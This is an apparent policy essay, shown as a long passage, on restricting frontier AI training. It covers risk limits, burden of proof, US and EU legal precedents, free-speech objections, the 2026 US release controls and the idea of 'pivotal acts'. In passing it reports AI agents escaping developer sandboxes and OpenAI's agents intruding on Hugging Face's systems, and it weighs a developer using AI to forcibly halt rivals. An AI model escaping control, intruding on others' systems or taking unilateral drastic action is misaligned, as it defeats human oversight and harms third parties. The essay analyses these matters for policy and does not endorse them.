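Koessler and colleagues want governments to explore limits on acceptable risk for AI. If a company has to state the acceptable risk beforehand, it can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But they don't think the decision to allow a training run should rest on the number alone, because nobody can estimate the risk reliably enough to compare it with the limit. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail. The relevant information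 is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about possible attackers. Companies subject to a limit would also be tempted to produce low estimates, and an inspector would struggle to prove that a risk the company put at one in a million was really one in a thousand.

One proposal is to use risk limits, for now, mainly to help choose capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Officials might decide how much additional risk of a biological attack they would tolerate, estimate how skilled in biology a model must be to exceed it, and have developers test for that skill. Testers can measure a skill much more easily than a risk, but officials would still need the weak risk estimate to choose the threshold.

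It also matters which risks a limit counts. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced them with a limit of one in 10,000 for all three together. If each AI training run had its own limit, the risks could still add up across runs. Koessler and colleagues also warn against letting each company count only the risk it adds to what its rivals will do anyway. Every company might then behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

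### The sceptics' case

Broughel thinks arguments about extinction often amount to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger talks someone out of his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems worth the money. If any chance of saving humanity justifies any cost, a government could bankrupt the country guarding against risks that don't exist. Broughel would instead require evidence that a problem exists and that the proposed solution would work.

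This is a good reply to someone who wants to ban a training run because of a one-in-a-million risk, but it is weak against someone who believes the risk is 5%, since people insure their houses against much less likely losses.

Broughel would also rather rely on markets and growing wealth to cope with problems, which he calls resilience, than prevent them by regulation. He compares the two approaches in eight scenarios and finds resilience better in four and prevention clearly better in none. But counting scenarios ignores how likely each one is and how bad it would be, and no amount of wealth helps people recover from extinction. Broughel admits that society may get only one chance with such a risk. In 2023 he expected early signs of trouble before any AI apocalypse. The incidents of 2026 are arguably such signs, so even his wait-and-see approach now supports more action than it did then.

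Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is more fundamental. They think a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or a good record of similar predictions, and that forecasters of extinction by AI have none of these.

They use a thought experiment to show why a good forecasting record doesn't prove that someone's estimates of tiny risks are accurate. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. Under one common scoring method, it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better, and under another, about a trillion. A brilliant forecaster of elections could therefore greatly exaggerate tiny risks without anyone noticing. They suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who expect AI to change the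 world are more likely to study it.

Some writers conclude that a liberal government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think it should not restrict AI development and should instead choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly against treating these probabilities as measurements, and their argument also applies to the cost-benefit rule, since no forecaster can show accuracy to within 0.075 points. The rule is more useful for showing what people disagree about than for producing an answer. But an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. Another reader of the essay raised this objection and asked whether policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting development would probably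 *increase* the risk of extinction, even though they say nobody can estimate that risk.

### What delay costs people now alive

About 62 million people die every year. Bostrom, who is better known for warning about extinction, argues that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. If a year's delay led to all 62 million deaths, the delay would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.78 percentage points to save as many lives on average as it lost. That is roughly ten times the reduction in the earlier example.

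He calculates that launching superintelligence would increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it immediately kills everyone is below about 97%. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence, if it went well, would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and give them an average of another 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, life expectancy increases when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people an average of only 60 more years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

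This calculation compares launching immediately with never launching, but many restrictions would only delay a launch. When Bostrom allows for delay, the best length depends on how fast waiting lowers the risk. It is longest when safety research moves at an intermediate speed, because a short wait is enough if research is very fast and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. He usually finds a best delay of less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow.

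Bostrom's basic model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which would be 200 million people, more than three times the actual number. If safety research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, it would be worth waiting until the risk had fallen to about 19% with Bostrom's death rate, or about 6% with the actual one. The error shrinks over several decades because the people now alive will grow old.

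Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* (2026) criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations, people's actual preferences and their consent. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom does note that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. When he allows for this kind of caution, the delays he finds best become somewhat longer.

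Bostrom says his results don't imply any particular policy. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* went further, saying the calculation has "close to zero relevance for policy". That dismissal is unfair to people who are old or seriously ill, who may have little time to wait and have a real interest in faster progress.

Bostrom's paper recommends that, in many of his scenarios, developers reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the real system. This is an argument for restricting release instead of training, but it assumes that a company can keep a dangerous system under control during the pause. The escapes of 2026 give good reason to doubt that assumption.

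### Who should bear the burden of proof

With evidence this thin, the decision often depends on who has to prove their case, because that side loses if nobody can prove anything.

Broughel puts the burden of proof on people who want regulation before harm occurs, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect those who would restrict freedom to justify their risk estimates. This protects developers from officials who could otherwise stop anything by imagining a disaster. But if the government has to prove that a training run will cause a catastrophe, it may never act in time. The company also holds much of the evidence, and this rule would give it a reason not to look for danger. Ramakrishnan similarly feared that lawsuits would discourage testing.

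Häggström wants developers to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. They create the danger and know the most about it, so placing the burden on them seems fairer. But by his own argument, no finite number of tests can show that a model is safe. Unless someone specifies what evidence would be enough, his requirement amounts to a ban. Officials might also demand too much, since the public would blame them for a disaster but would never hear about a medicine that a cancelled model might have discovered. Large companies could meet those demands more easily than small ones.

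One way to set the threshold is to compare the harm from the two possible mistakes. If allowing a dangerous run would do 99 times as much harm as stopping a safe one, an official should stop any run with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the mistakes were equally bad, she should stop a run only if it was more likely dangerous than not. A two-week pause for an inspection should therefore require much less evidence than a permanent ban, because stopping a safe run for two weeks does less harm.

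The government and the developer can also share the burden of proof. To stop a training run, the government could first have to describe a credible way the run could cause mass harm, support this with test results or past incidents, and explain why stopping the run would help. The developer, which has the logs and controls the tests, would then have to show that its safeguards would prevent that harm, not every conceivable one. This arrangement would miss dangers that nobody had thought of. A hostile official could also keep inventing new dangers, so someone independent would have to judge which ones are credible.

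Claims about benefits need the same scrutiny as claims about danger. A developer who says that a year's delay will cause 6 million deaths is forecasting the effects of medicines that don't exist yet, and Bostrom assumes 1,400 years of life from a technology nobody has built. Officials who disregard deaths from AI because they are speculative should also disregard speculative cures.

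## What existing law allows before harm occurs

American and European law already let officials forbid some activities that have not hurt anyone. Reactor builders and drug companies must prove that their planned reactors and drugs are safe enough. In other industries, the government must first show a danger. Legislators choose between these approaches one industry at a time, so the precedents show what Congress could do about AI training, but not what officials may do now.

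### Reactors and new drugs

Congress required licences for nuclear reactors in 1954, before the United States had any commercial nuclear power stations. Nobody may build or run a reactor without permission from what is now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The applicant must give the Commission "reasonable assurance" that the reactor will not endanger public health and safety. Courts have held that this standard requires adequate protection rather than zero risk.

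Traditionally, a company needed one permit to build a nuclear reactor and a second to run it. In 1961, the Supreme Court let regulators approve construction of an experimental reactor near Detroit while some safety questions were still open, because the company would have to answer them before switching it on. AI training is harder to divide this way because an agent may escape while its developer is still building the model, whereas constructing a reactor exposes nobody to radiation.

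In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, even if the drug has never harmed anyone. Congress introduced the safety requirement in 1938, a year after a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Since 1962, companies have also had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a new drug works.

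However, a chemist can invent a drug and test it on animals without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before giving the drug to people, the company must send the FDA a plan, and it may start after 30 days unless the agency orders a halt, for example because volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. Drug law therefore supports controls on releasing a model more directly than controls on training one. It supports the latter only if a training run resembles a clinical trial more than it resembles early laboratory research. After the break-ins of 2026, the comparison to a clinical trial is fair, except that people in a drug trial have agreed to take part.

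### Lead in petrol

Some laws allow an activity until a regulator finds that it is dangerous. The leading American case on how much the regulator must prove is the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Congress had authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The EPA found that lead from car exhausts posed a significant risk, especially to city children, and ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol to an average of half a gram per gallon over five years. Manufacturers objected that the EPA hadn't proved actual harm. Harm from exhaust lead was hard to prove because people also take in lead from food and old paint, and lead in the blood has the same effect whatever its source.

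The manufacturers won at first in the D.C. Circuit, in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). The majority wanted factual support for the claims that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies and that this amount caused a significant health hazard. The full court then reheard the case and upheld the limits by five votes to four.

Judge Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that a hurricane can endanger a town that comes through unscathed, so a regulator can find danger without proof of harm. He treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so even a small chance of a terrible harm can justify regulation. He relied on a case in which another appeals court had ordered a mining company to stop dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior. That court acted on an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" that drinking the waste caused cancer,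 but it gave the company a reasonable time to stop because the risk was somewhat remote.

If Congress used similar words about AI, a regulator could act against a training run with a small chance of killing many people, although no run has killed anyone. But the manufacturers in *Ethyl* accepted that lead is poisonous in high concentrations and disputed only how much the exhaust fumes mattered. AI experts disagree about whether the feared catastrophes are even possible.

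The decision depended on the statute's wording. Under another section of the same Act, the EPA could list a pollutant only if it had an "adverse effect" on health, and the D.C. Circuit read this as requiring actual harm. The judges also deferred heavily to the EPA's interpretation of its powers, which courts can no longer do since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. That weakens the precedent only slightly, because the judges also said they thought the interpretation was correct.

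### Benzene and significant risk

The US Supreme Court was stricter about a different statute in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene decision. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Researchers had linked benzene to leukaemia, but mostly at much higher exposures. The agency assumed that no amount of a cancer-causing substance was safe unless industry proved otherwise, so it set the lowest limit it thought feasible. Employers would have had to spend about $266 million on equipment to reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers.

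The Court struck the limit down. Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by three other justices, wrote that the agency must first find a significant risk, because a workplace can be safe without being risk-free. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a glass of chlorinated water clearly insignificant, but thought a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes.

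Only two justices joined Stevens's discussion of proof. He wrote that the agency had to show it was more likely than not that a significant risk existed. It did not have to wait for deaths, calculate an exact probability or approach scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. He also noted that Congress had sometimes required industry to prove a substance safe instead.

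Stevens's "more likely than not" applies to the risk, not to the harm, so an AI regulator wouldn't have to show that a catastrophe was probable. The test could still stop it from acting when experts disagree. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials see a 40% chance that a certain kind of run carries a one-in-a-hundred risk of mass death, and a 60% chance that it carries none. The overall risk is one in 250, four times the level at which Stevens thought a reasonable person might act. But because the officials think the run is probably harmless, they would lose on one reading of the test. The government's lawyers would reply that the test should use the overall risk of one in 250. Stevens did not have to choose between these readings, and Congress could settle the matter by writing a lower standard of proof into the statute.

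### Antibiotics in animal feed

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a European Union court considered a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Some scientists feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people and make related human medicines useless. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the judgment, reports that the Council of the EU withdrew permission for four such feed additives in December 1998. Nobody had proved that virginiamycin in feed had made a person's infection untreatable, and the EU's own scientific committee saw no immediate risk to public health.

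The court upheld the ban. It held that officials may act before harm occurs and without conclusive evidence that the risk is real, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. There must be some probability of harm, according to the court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The Council could depart from its committee's advice if it gave scientific reasons of comparable weight.

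This is the closest of the three cases to a danger that has never materialised. Under the same test, a regulator could probably rely on evidence that earlier models had escaped from their sandboxes and that the new one would be better at attacking hospitals or power grids. A purely theoretical argument about a superintelligent machine's goals might count as conjecture. Ferri (2025), who reviewed the EU case law, thinks the precautionary principle could be key to acting in an emergency before the science is certain.

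Forrester and Hanekamp (2006), in *Precaution, Science and Jurisprudence*, complain that officials claim to respect scientific opinion but base their decisions on policy. Forrester had represented Pfizer in the case, but the Council did reject its own committee's conclusion. An AI regulator with the same freedom could stop a training run that most of its scientific advisers considered safe.

### Whether training a model is speech

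AI developers can claim that their products are speech, which manufacturers of lead and benzene could not. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that stop speech before it happens.

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s, the government required an export licence to post encryption software online, where foreigners could copy it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, and Peter Junger, a law professor, sued. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is expression when cryptographers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the licensing rule was an unlawful prior restraint. A year later, the Sixth Circuit agreed in Junger's case that the First Amendment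 protects source code, but added that judges should also consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which nobody reads. They liken weights to object code, the form of a program that machines run, and claim that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*, but the judges expressly left that question open. Developers can't rely heavily on *Bernstein* either, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The conclusion about weights is plausible, but no court has settled the question.

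Developers have a better argument that a licence to train a model could burden the people who write with the model or read its output. This argument doesn't depend on anyone reading the weights. Developers can point to a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on ink and paper because it burdened newspapers, although ink and paper are not speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people use a model to create.

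The government could respond by citing a 1986 case in which the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because people used it for prostitution, under a law that had nothing to do with books. Similarly, a rule that stops a training run because agents might escape has little to do with what the model would say. A court would probably call the rule content-neutral and require only that it substantially advance an important public interest. But if officials stop a run because the model might explain how to make a pathogen, they are objecting to what it would say. They would then have to show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test that governments often fail.

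Escaping agents are the easier danger to address without regulating speech, but Mark and Scher warn that some judges may find a loss of control too abstract. They think judges would take biological weapons more seriously. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. But those groups had already killed many people, so *Holder* only weakly supports acting on a danger that has never materialised.

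When a licence does restrict speech, officials need clear standards and must decide quickly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal. The duty to justify a refusal is hard to combine with a licence modelled on drug approval, in which the applicant has to prove safety. Even for a content-neutral licence, the Supreme Court expected adequate standards and access to a court in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), so Mark and Scher, who cite the case, go too far in saying that such a licence needs none of these safeguards. A licence that let an official refuse any training run he considered unwise would be open to legal challenge whether or not it was content-neutral.

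Courts would be more likely to strike down a total ban if they treated training as speech. Mark and Scher think the government would then have to prove something close to "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a standard they take from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. Only two of the nine justices signed the opinion containing that phrase, though lawyers often treat it as the test. A federal judge did stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A rule that covers only training is safer in court, because training a model on a company's own machines is much less obviously communication than publishing research or weights.

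### Hearings and compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to use fair procedures before it takes away someone's property. Mark and Scher doubt that a developer has a protected interest in a model that doesn't exist yet, but they warn that money the developer has already spent could support a claim. They advise Congress to specify when a developer's entitlement begins and to let licences expire.

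Withdrawing a licence is harder. In 1971, the Supreme Court held that Georgia couldn't suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might have been at fault. Officials can act before a hearing in an emergency. In 1908, the Court let Chicago's health inspectors seize rotten poultry without one, because the owner could sue afterwards. By the same reasoning, a regulator could halt a training run while AI agents were outside the developer's control and hear the developer's side soon after.

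The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, but this rarely helps a business that the law forbids. After Kansas banned making beer, the brewer Peter Mugler said his $10,000 brewery was worth no more than $2,500. In 1887, the Supreme Court awarded him nothing, because a state may forbid uses of property that it considers harmful. Courts now usually weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and the nature of the government's action.

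Under that test, the imaginary laboratory that spent $2 billion before a ban would have a plausible claim for compensation if no rule existed when it started. It would probably still lose, because it could keep its machines and sell a smaller model. If the government took over the machines for its own research, the government would have to pay the market price. Nozick's rule gives much the same answers, although it depends on whether the ban disadvantages the laboratory, while the court in *Mugler* considered whether the state could forbid the business at all.

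### What officials could do without a new law

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not use its general authority over power-station emissions to shift the country's electricity from coal to other sources. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of such economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has clear authority to license frontier AI, and they are almost certainly right. Congress also couldn't just tell an agency to make AI safe. In the Benzene case, Justice Stevens warned that giving an agency power to regulate any risk, however small, might unconstitutionally transfer lawmaking to it.

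In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) found no "clean" fit for AI licensing among existing agencies, but suggested the Departments of Commerce and Energy as possible licensing authorities. His case for Commerce relied partly on a 2023 order in which President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

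A later president could demand such reports again. The Defense Production Act also lets the president put military orders first and allocate scarce materials, and an aggressive administration might try to use these powers to redirect a developer's chips. But Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for national defence, and a court would probably not let a president use it to require safety licences. Most of the Act also lapses unless Congress renews it every few years.

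The Commerce Department can use export controls to stop a company from sending advanced chips abroad, and could restrict exports of model weights. These controls don't cover an American company that trains a model in the United States and sends nothing to foreigners. The president's emergency economic powers likewise require a foreign threat and usually a foreign interest in the property being restricted.

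The Federal Trade Commission can act before consumers are injured, because its authority covers unfair business practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury. It has also made companies delete models. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum agreed to destroy facial-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent, but by then it had already misled its customers. If the Commission tried to make every frontier developer get permission before training, it would face the same major-questions objection as the EPA.

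Courts have an older power to stop a nuisance before it injures anyone. In 1981, the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical waste site in the village of Wilsonville and remove the waste. Nobody had been hurt, but experts testified that the chemicals could explode, or leak as the ground subsided over an old mine. The judges thought serious harm was highly probable. One added that a court should require less probability when the possible harm is more severe, much as Wright had argued about lead. A state attorney general could sue on this basis if a developer's agents kept escaping. Such a suit would be very difficult against a first training run with no record of trouble, and a judge would have to assess the danger without an expert agency's help.

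### Right-to-compute laws

In April 2025, Montana became the first state to pass a "right to compute" law. Under the law, any government action that restricts people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The law defines those resources broadly enough to include hardware, software and machine learning.

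Montana's test is close to the strictest one courts use for restrictions on speech, but a developer could invoke it without first persuading a judge that training is speech. The legislature's examples of compelling interests include action against fraud and harmful deepfakes but not catastrophes from training. The list isn't exhaustive, though, and judges would accept that preventing mass deaths is compelling. The state would have more trouble showing that a restriction is "demonstrably necessary", because a developer could argue that inspections or better sandboxes would be enough, and the state would have to show that they wouldn't.

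A court would probably not let the state make unlicensed training illegal and then claim that the right no longer applied. The word "lawful" seems to permit this, but that reading would leave the law with almost no effect.

Montana's right-to-compute law would not block a federal licence, because a valid federal statute overrides state law. A later Montana legislature could also amend or repeal the law to introduce a state licence. The law mainly affects state agencies and local governments that try to restrict computing under general powers. New Hampshire legislators have proposed putting a right to compute in the state constitution. That would be a more serious obstacle, because a later legislature could not repeal it alone.

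## Who may do the restricting: governments, a leading company or other states

Someone can prove that a training run is too dangerous to continue without proving that he has the authority to stop it. Similarly, a health inspector may close a restaurant with rats in its kitchen, but the owner of the restaurant across the street may not, even if he saw the rats first.

Who has the right to intervene matters more for a frontier training run than in an emergency, when anyone in the room may grab the arm of the man with the revolver. A training run lasts for weeks, and whoever restricts it gains power over an industry by judging a danger that experts disagree about and perhaps choosing which of several similar runs to stop.

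### Consent and the veto

Häggström, drawing on Hansson, concludes that informed consent, which lets a surgeon's patient decide whether to accept a risk, doesn't suit large engineering projects. If a company needed consent from everyone it endangered, one refusal would stop any project that affects many people. Even if all but one in a million of the world's eight billion people agreed, 8,000 would still object. If the company didn't need everyone's consent, some people would bear the risk without having accepted it. Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

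A unanimity rule also can't settle whether training may go ahead until somebody has chosen what happens when people disagree. Requiring everyone's consent to training would let one worried person stop a run, but developers could demand that a ban require everyone's consent too, which would let any one of them block it and keep training.

Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democracy. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and in 2025 he thought neither condition was met. He adds that the companies' plans will probably transform work and society even if they succeed, which is another reason to ask the public first.

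A vote isn't the kind of consent a surgeon needs, since the losing side can't opt out. But somebody has to decide, and a vote counts each citizen equally and lets citizens replace officials who decide badly. It also partly answers the complaint that a company dominates people when their safety depends on decisions they can't contest. Nozick would object that a majority can't create new rights, but a legislature may not need a new right to stop a dangerous training run. If individuals already have a right to defend themselves against the danger, the vote only settles who judges how large the danger is.

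### People who have no vote

About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States. An AI system that escaped human control could kill people everywhere, but American voters can accept that risk only for themselves, because the other 96% have no say in what Congress allows.

This is a stronger objection to permitting a run than to forbidding one. If Congress allows the run, it exposes Kenyans to a danger they never agreed to, whereas forbidding it may make them wait longer for new medicines. Someone who thinks that delay would cause millions of deaths will find the two cases more alike, because most of those deaths would also be outside the United States. Even then, most people think it is worse to endanger a stranger than to fail to develop a medicine for him.

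A global referendum is unrealistic. A treaty would at least give other governments a say, though many of them aren't accountable to their own voters. Congress could also require a regulator to count foreign deaths equally with American ones, which would protect foreigners' interests without giving them control over the decision.

### Huemer's case for tyranny

A government strong enough to prevent every catastrophe might itself be dangerous. The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, found this problem hard to answer. He observed that as technology advances, people can produce larger effects at lower cost, and that nearly anything that can do great good can also do great harm. If that continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everyone cheaply.

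Huemer assumes only that people vary and that somebody among eight billion would do it, not that people are wicked. If each person had just a one-in-a-billion chance of trying in any given year, there would still be about eight attempts a year.

Huemer considered three solutions. Governments could control only the most dangerous technologies, but they might not recognise all of them in time. People could build defences, but destroying things is usually easier than protecting them. Or everyone, including officials, could live under constant surveillance, so that others could intervene as soon as someone began to do something destructive. Huemer disliked this last option and asked his readers for a better one. When one replied that states had themselves ruined whole peoples, he agreed but said that this didn't reduce the danger from individuals.

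For now, frontier training is a good candidate for the first of these solutions. It takes an enormous number of chips and only a handful of companies do it, so a government can watch them without watching everybody. That may not last. If better algorithms halved the necessary computation every year, a run that now needs 100,000 chips for a month would need about 100 in ten years. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of firms and universities, and Huemer's dilemma would be much closer to applying.

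*Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay by a self-described classical liberal who opposes pauses and bans on AI development, starts from a similar fear of the state but reaches a more practical conclusion. It argues that once security agencies understand what frontier AI can do, they will try to keep it for themselves. In its view, libertarians who deny the danger only delay this, and would do better to help define a narrow role for the state in advance, with private institutions standing between officials and developers. The proposal leaves open who would choose those institutions and what would stop them from serving the companies they oversee, but the essay's prediction about security agencies soon looked fairly accurate.

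### The American release controls of 2026

In 2026 the United States began restricting frontier models without a statute written for that purpose. The restrictions covered release and access rather than training, but they show how officials may behave when they have power over AI companies and no settled procedure for using it.

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the order expressly ruled out using it to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

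Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its most powerful models. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

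In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It said officials had told it about one narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic claimed that other companies' models could do the same. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the government had assessed the risks itself (S&P Global, 2026).

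Lutnick relied on the Commerce Department's powers to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and to require a licence where an export might end up with foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown calls this use of the powers novel. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies since 2009 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. The rules on military intelligence name particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter covered every foreigner.

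The letter faced little review. Kessler said this kind of letter doesn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued anyway, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Meanwhile, Anthropic negotiated. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and withdrew the licence requirement altogether on June 30.

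The letter could have restricted training indirectly. Frontier developers employ many foreign engineers, and barring them from a model could slow or halt further work on it.

Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices had asked, rather than ordered, OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. OpenAI agreed. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the company sent officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback. OpenAI said this shouldn't become the "long-term default", and by July 8 the administration had cleared a general release.

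OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen Anthropic lose access to its own market. Kessler later said companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Such a request is in one way worse for a company than an order, because a company that agrees to it has no decision to appeal.

Critics on the left and right said this amounted to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order as a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in August but hadn't published it by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers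 out of the preview. The Center for American Progress warned that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other.

Officials can fairly reply that a model they believed was dangerous was already in public use, and that Congress had given them no better tools. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process. An emergency can justify acting before a hearing, as it did for Chicago's rotten poultry, but not keeping the rules secret for months afterwards. Officials may still have good reason to hide the details of a hacking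 test. Tech Policy Press suggests a sensible compromise, in which the tests stay classified but the government publishes the criteria that determine whether a developer faces review.

### A dominant developer as Nozick's agency

An AI company might be so far ahead, or control so many of the world's chips, that it could stop others from training rival models. That company might compare itself to Nozick's protective agency, whose power to forbid came from its strength rather than from any special right.

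The company has learned from training these systems how they misbehave and which safeguards fail, but most of what it knows concerns its own models. It can't see a rival's logs or test a rival's sandbox. Nozick's principle that people must check as well as they feasibly can before acting therefore favours an inspector with access to both companies.

A leading company's power doesn't entitle it to stop anyone else's training. Like any business, it may buy chips or decline to share its research, within the limits of competition law. But if it broke into a rival's computers to halt a training run, that would be the same kind of intrusion that OpenAI's agents committed against Hugging Face.

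The dominant company would also have to compensate the developers it stopped. It might do so in kind, by letting them use its model cheaply, much as Nozick's agency protected the independents it had disarmed. But the payment wouldn't test whether the ban was worthwhile, as it does for Nozick. If stopping a rival cost the rival $5 billion but raised the dominant company's profits by $20 billion, the company would willingly pay the $5 billion even if the rival's training run were perfectly safe.

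No one has authorised the company either. The agency's clients hired it to defend them, but the company's customers pay for a chatbot and haven't asked for protection from other chatbots. Most of the people at risk aren't customers. The company's staff could answer that they need no authorisation, because anyone may defend themselves against a serious danger and a rival's model could kill the staff too.

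That answer would be fair from someone who wasn't creating the same danger. Childs's argument against Nozick's agency implies that a developer that trains similar models behind similar safeguards can't call a rival's run intolerable without condemning its own. The developer would have a better claim if it had already stopped training them, but then it might not stay dominant for long.

### Pivotal acts

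Some AI safety researchers have argued that a leading developer might have to use an advanced AI system to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one, which they call a "pivotal act". Yudkowsky, who popularised the idea, gave the example of destroying the world's AI chips to illustrate the scale of action he had in mind, but he did not propose it as a plan.

The argument for letting a leading company stop its rivals starts from the fear that one careless developer could kill everybody, however careful the others are. If so, the leading company can't prevent this just by making its own AI safe. Governments might be too slow or too divided to stop the next company, and the leader may then have a few months in which only it can act. Damaging other people's property to stop them looks minor compared with extinction. If all these premises were true, it would be hard to insist that the company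 do nothing.

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch criticised people who intend to build an organisation that would shut down its rivals by force. He thought such an organisation would struggle to recruit trustworthy staff and would give everyone else a reason to distrust it. Rivals who learned of the plan might race harder, which would increase the danger. He also argued that although the world may need dangerous development to stop, one team need not stop it alone. A developer with proof of the danger could show it to governments and let them act.

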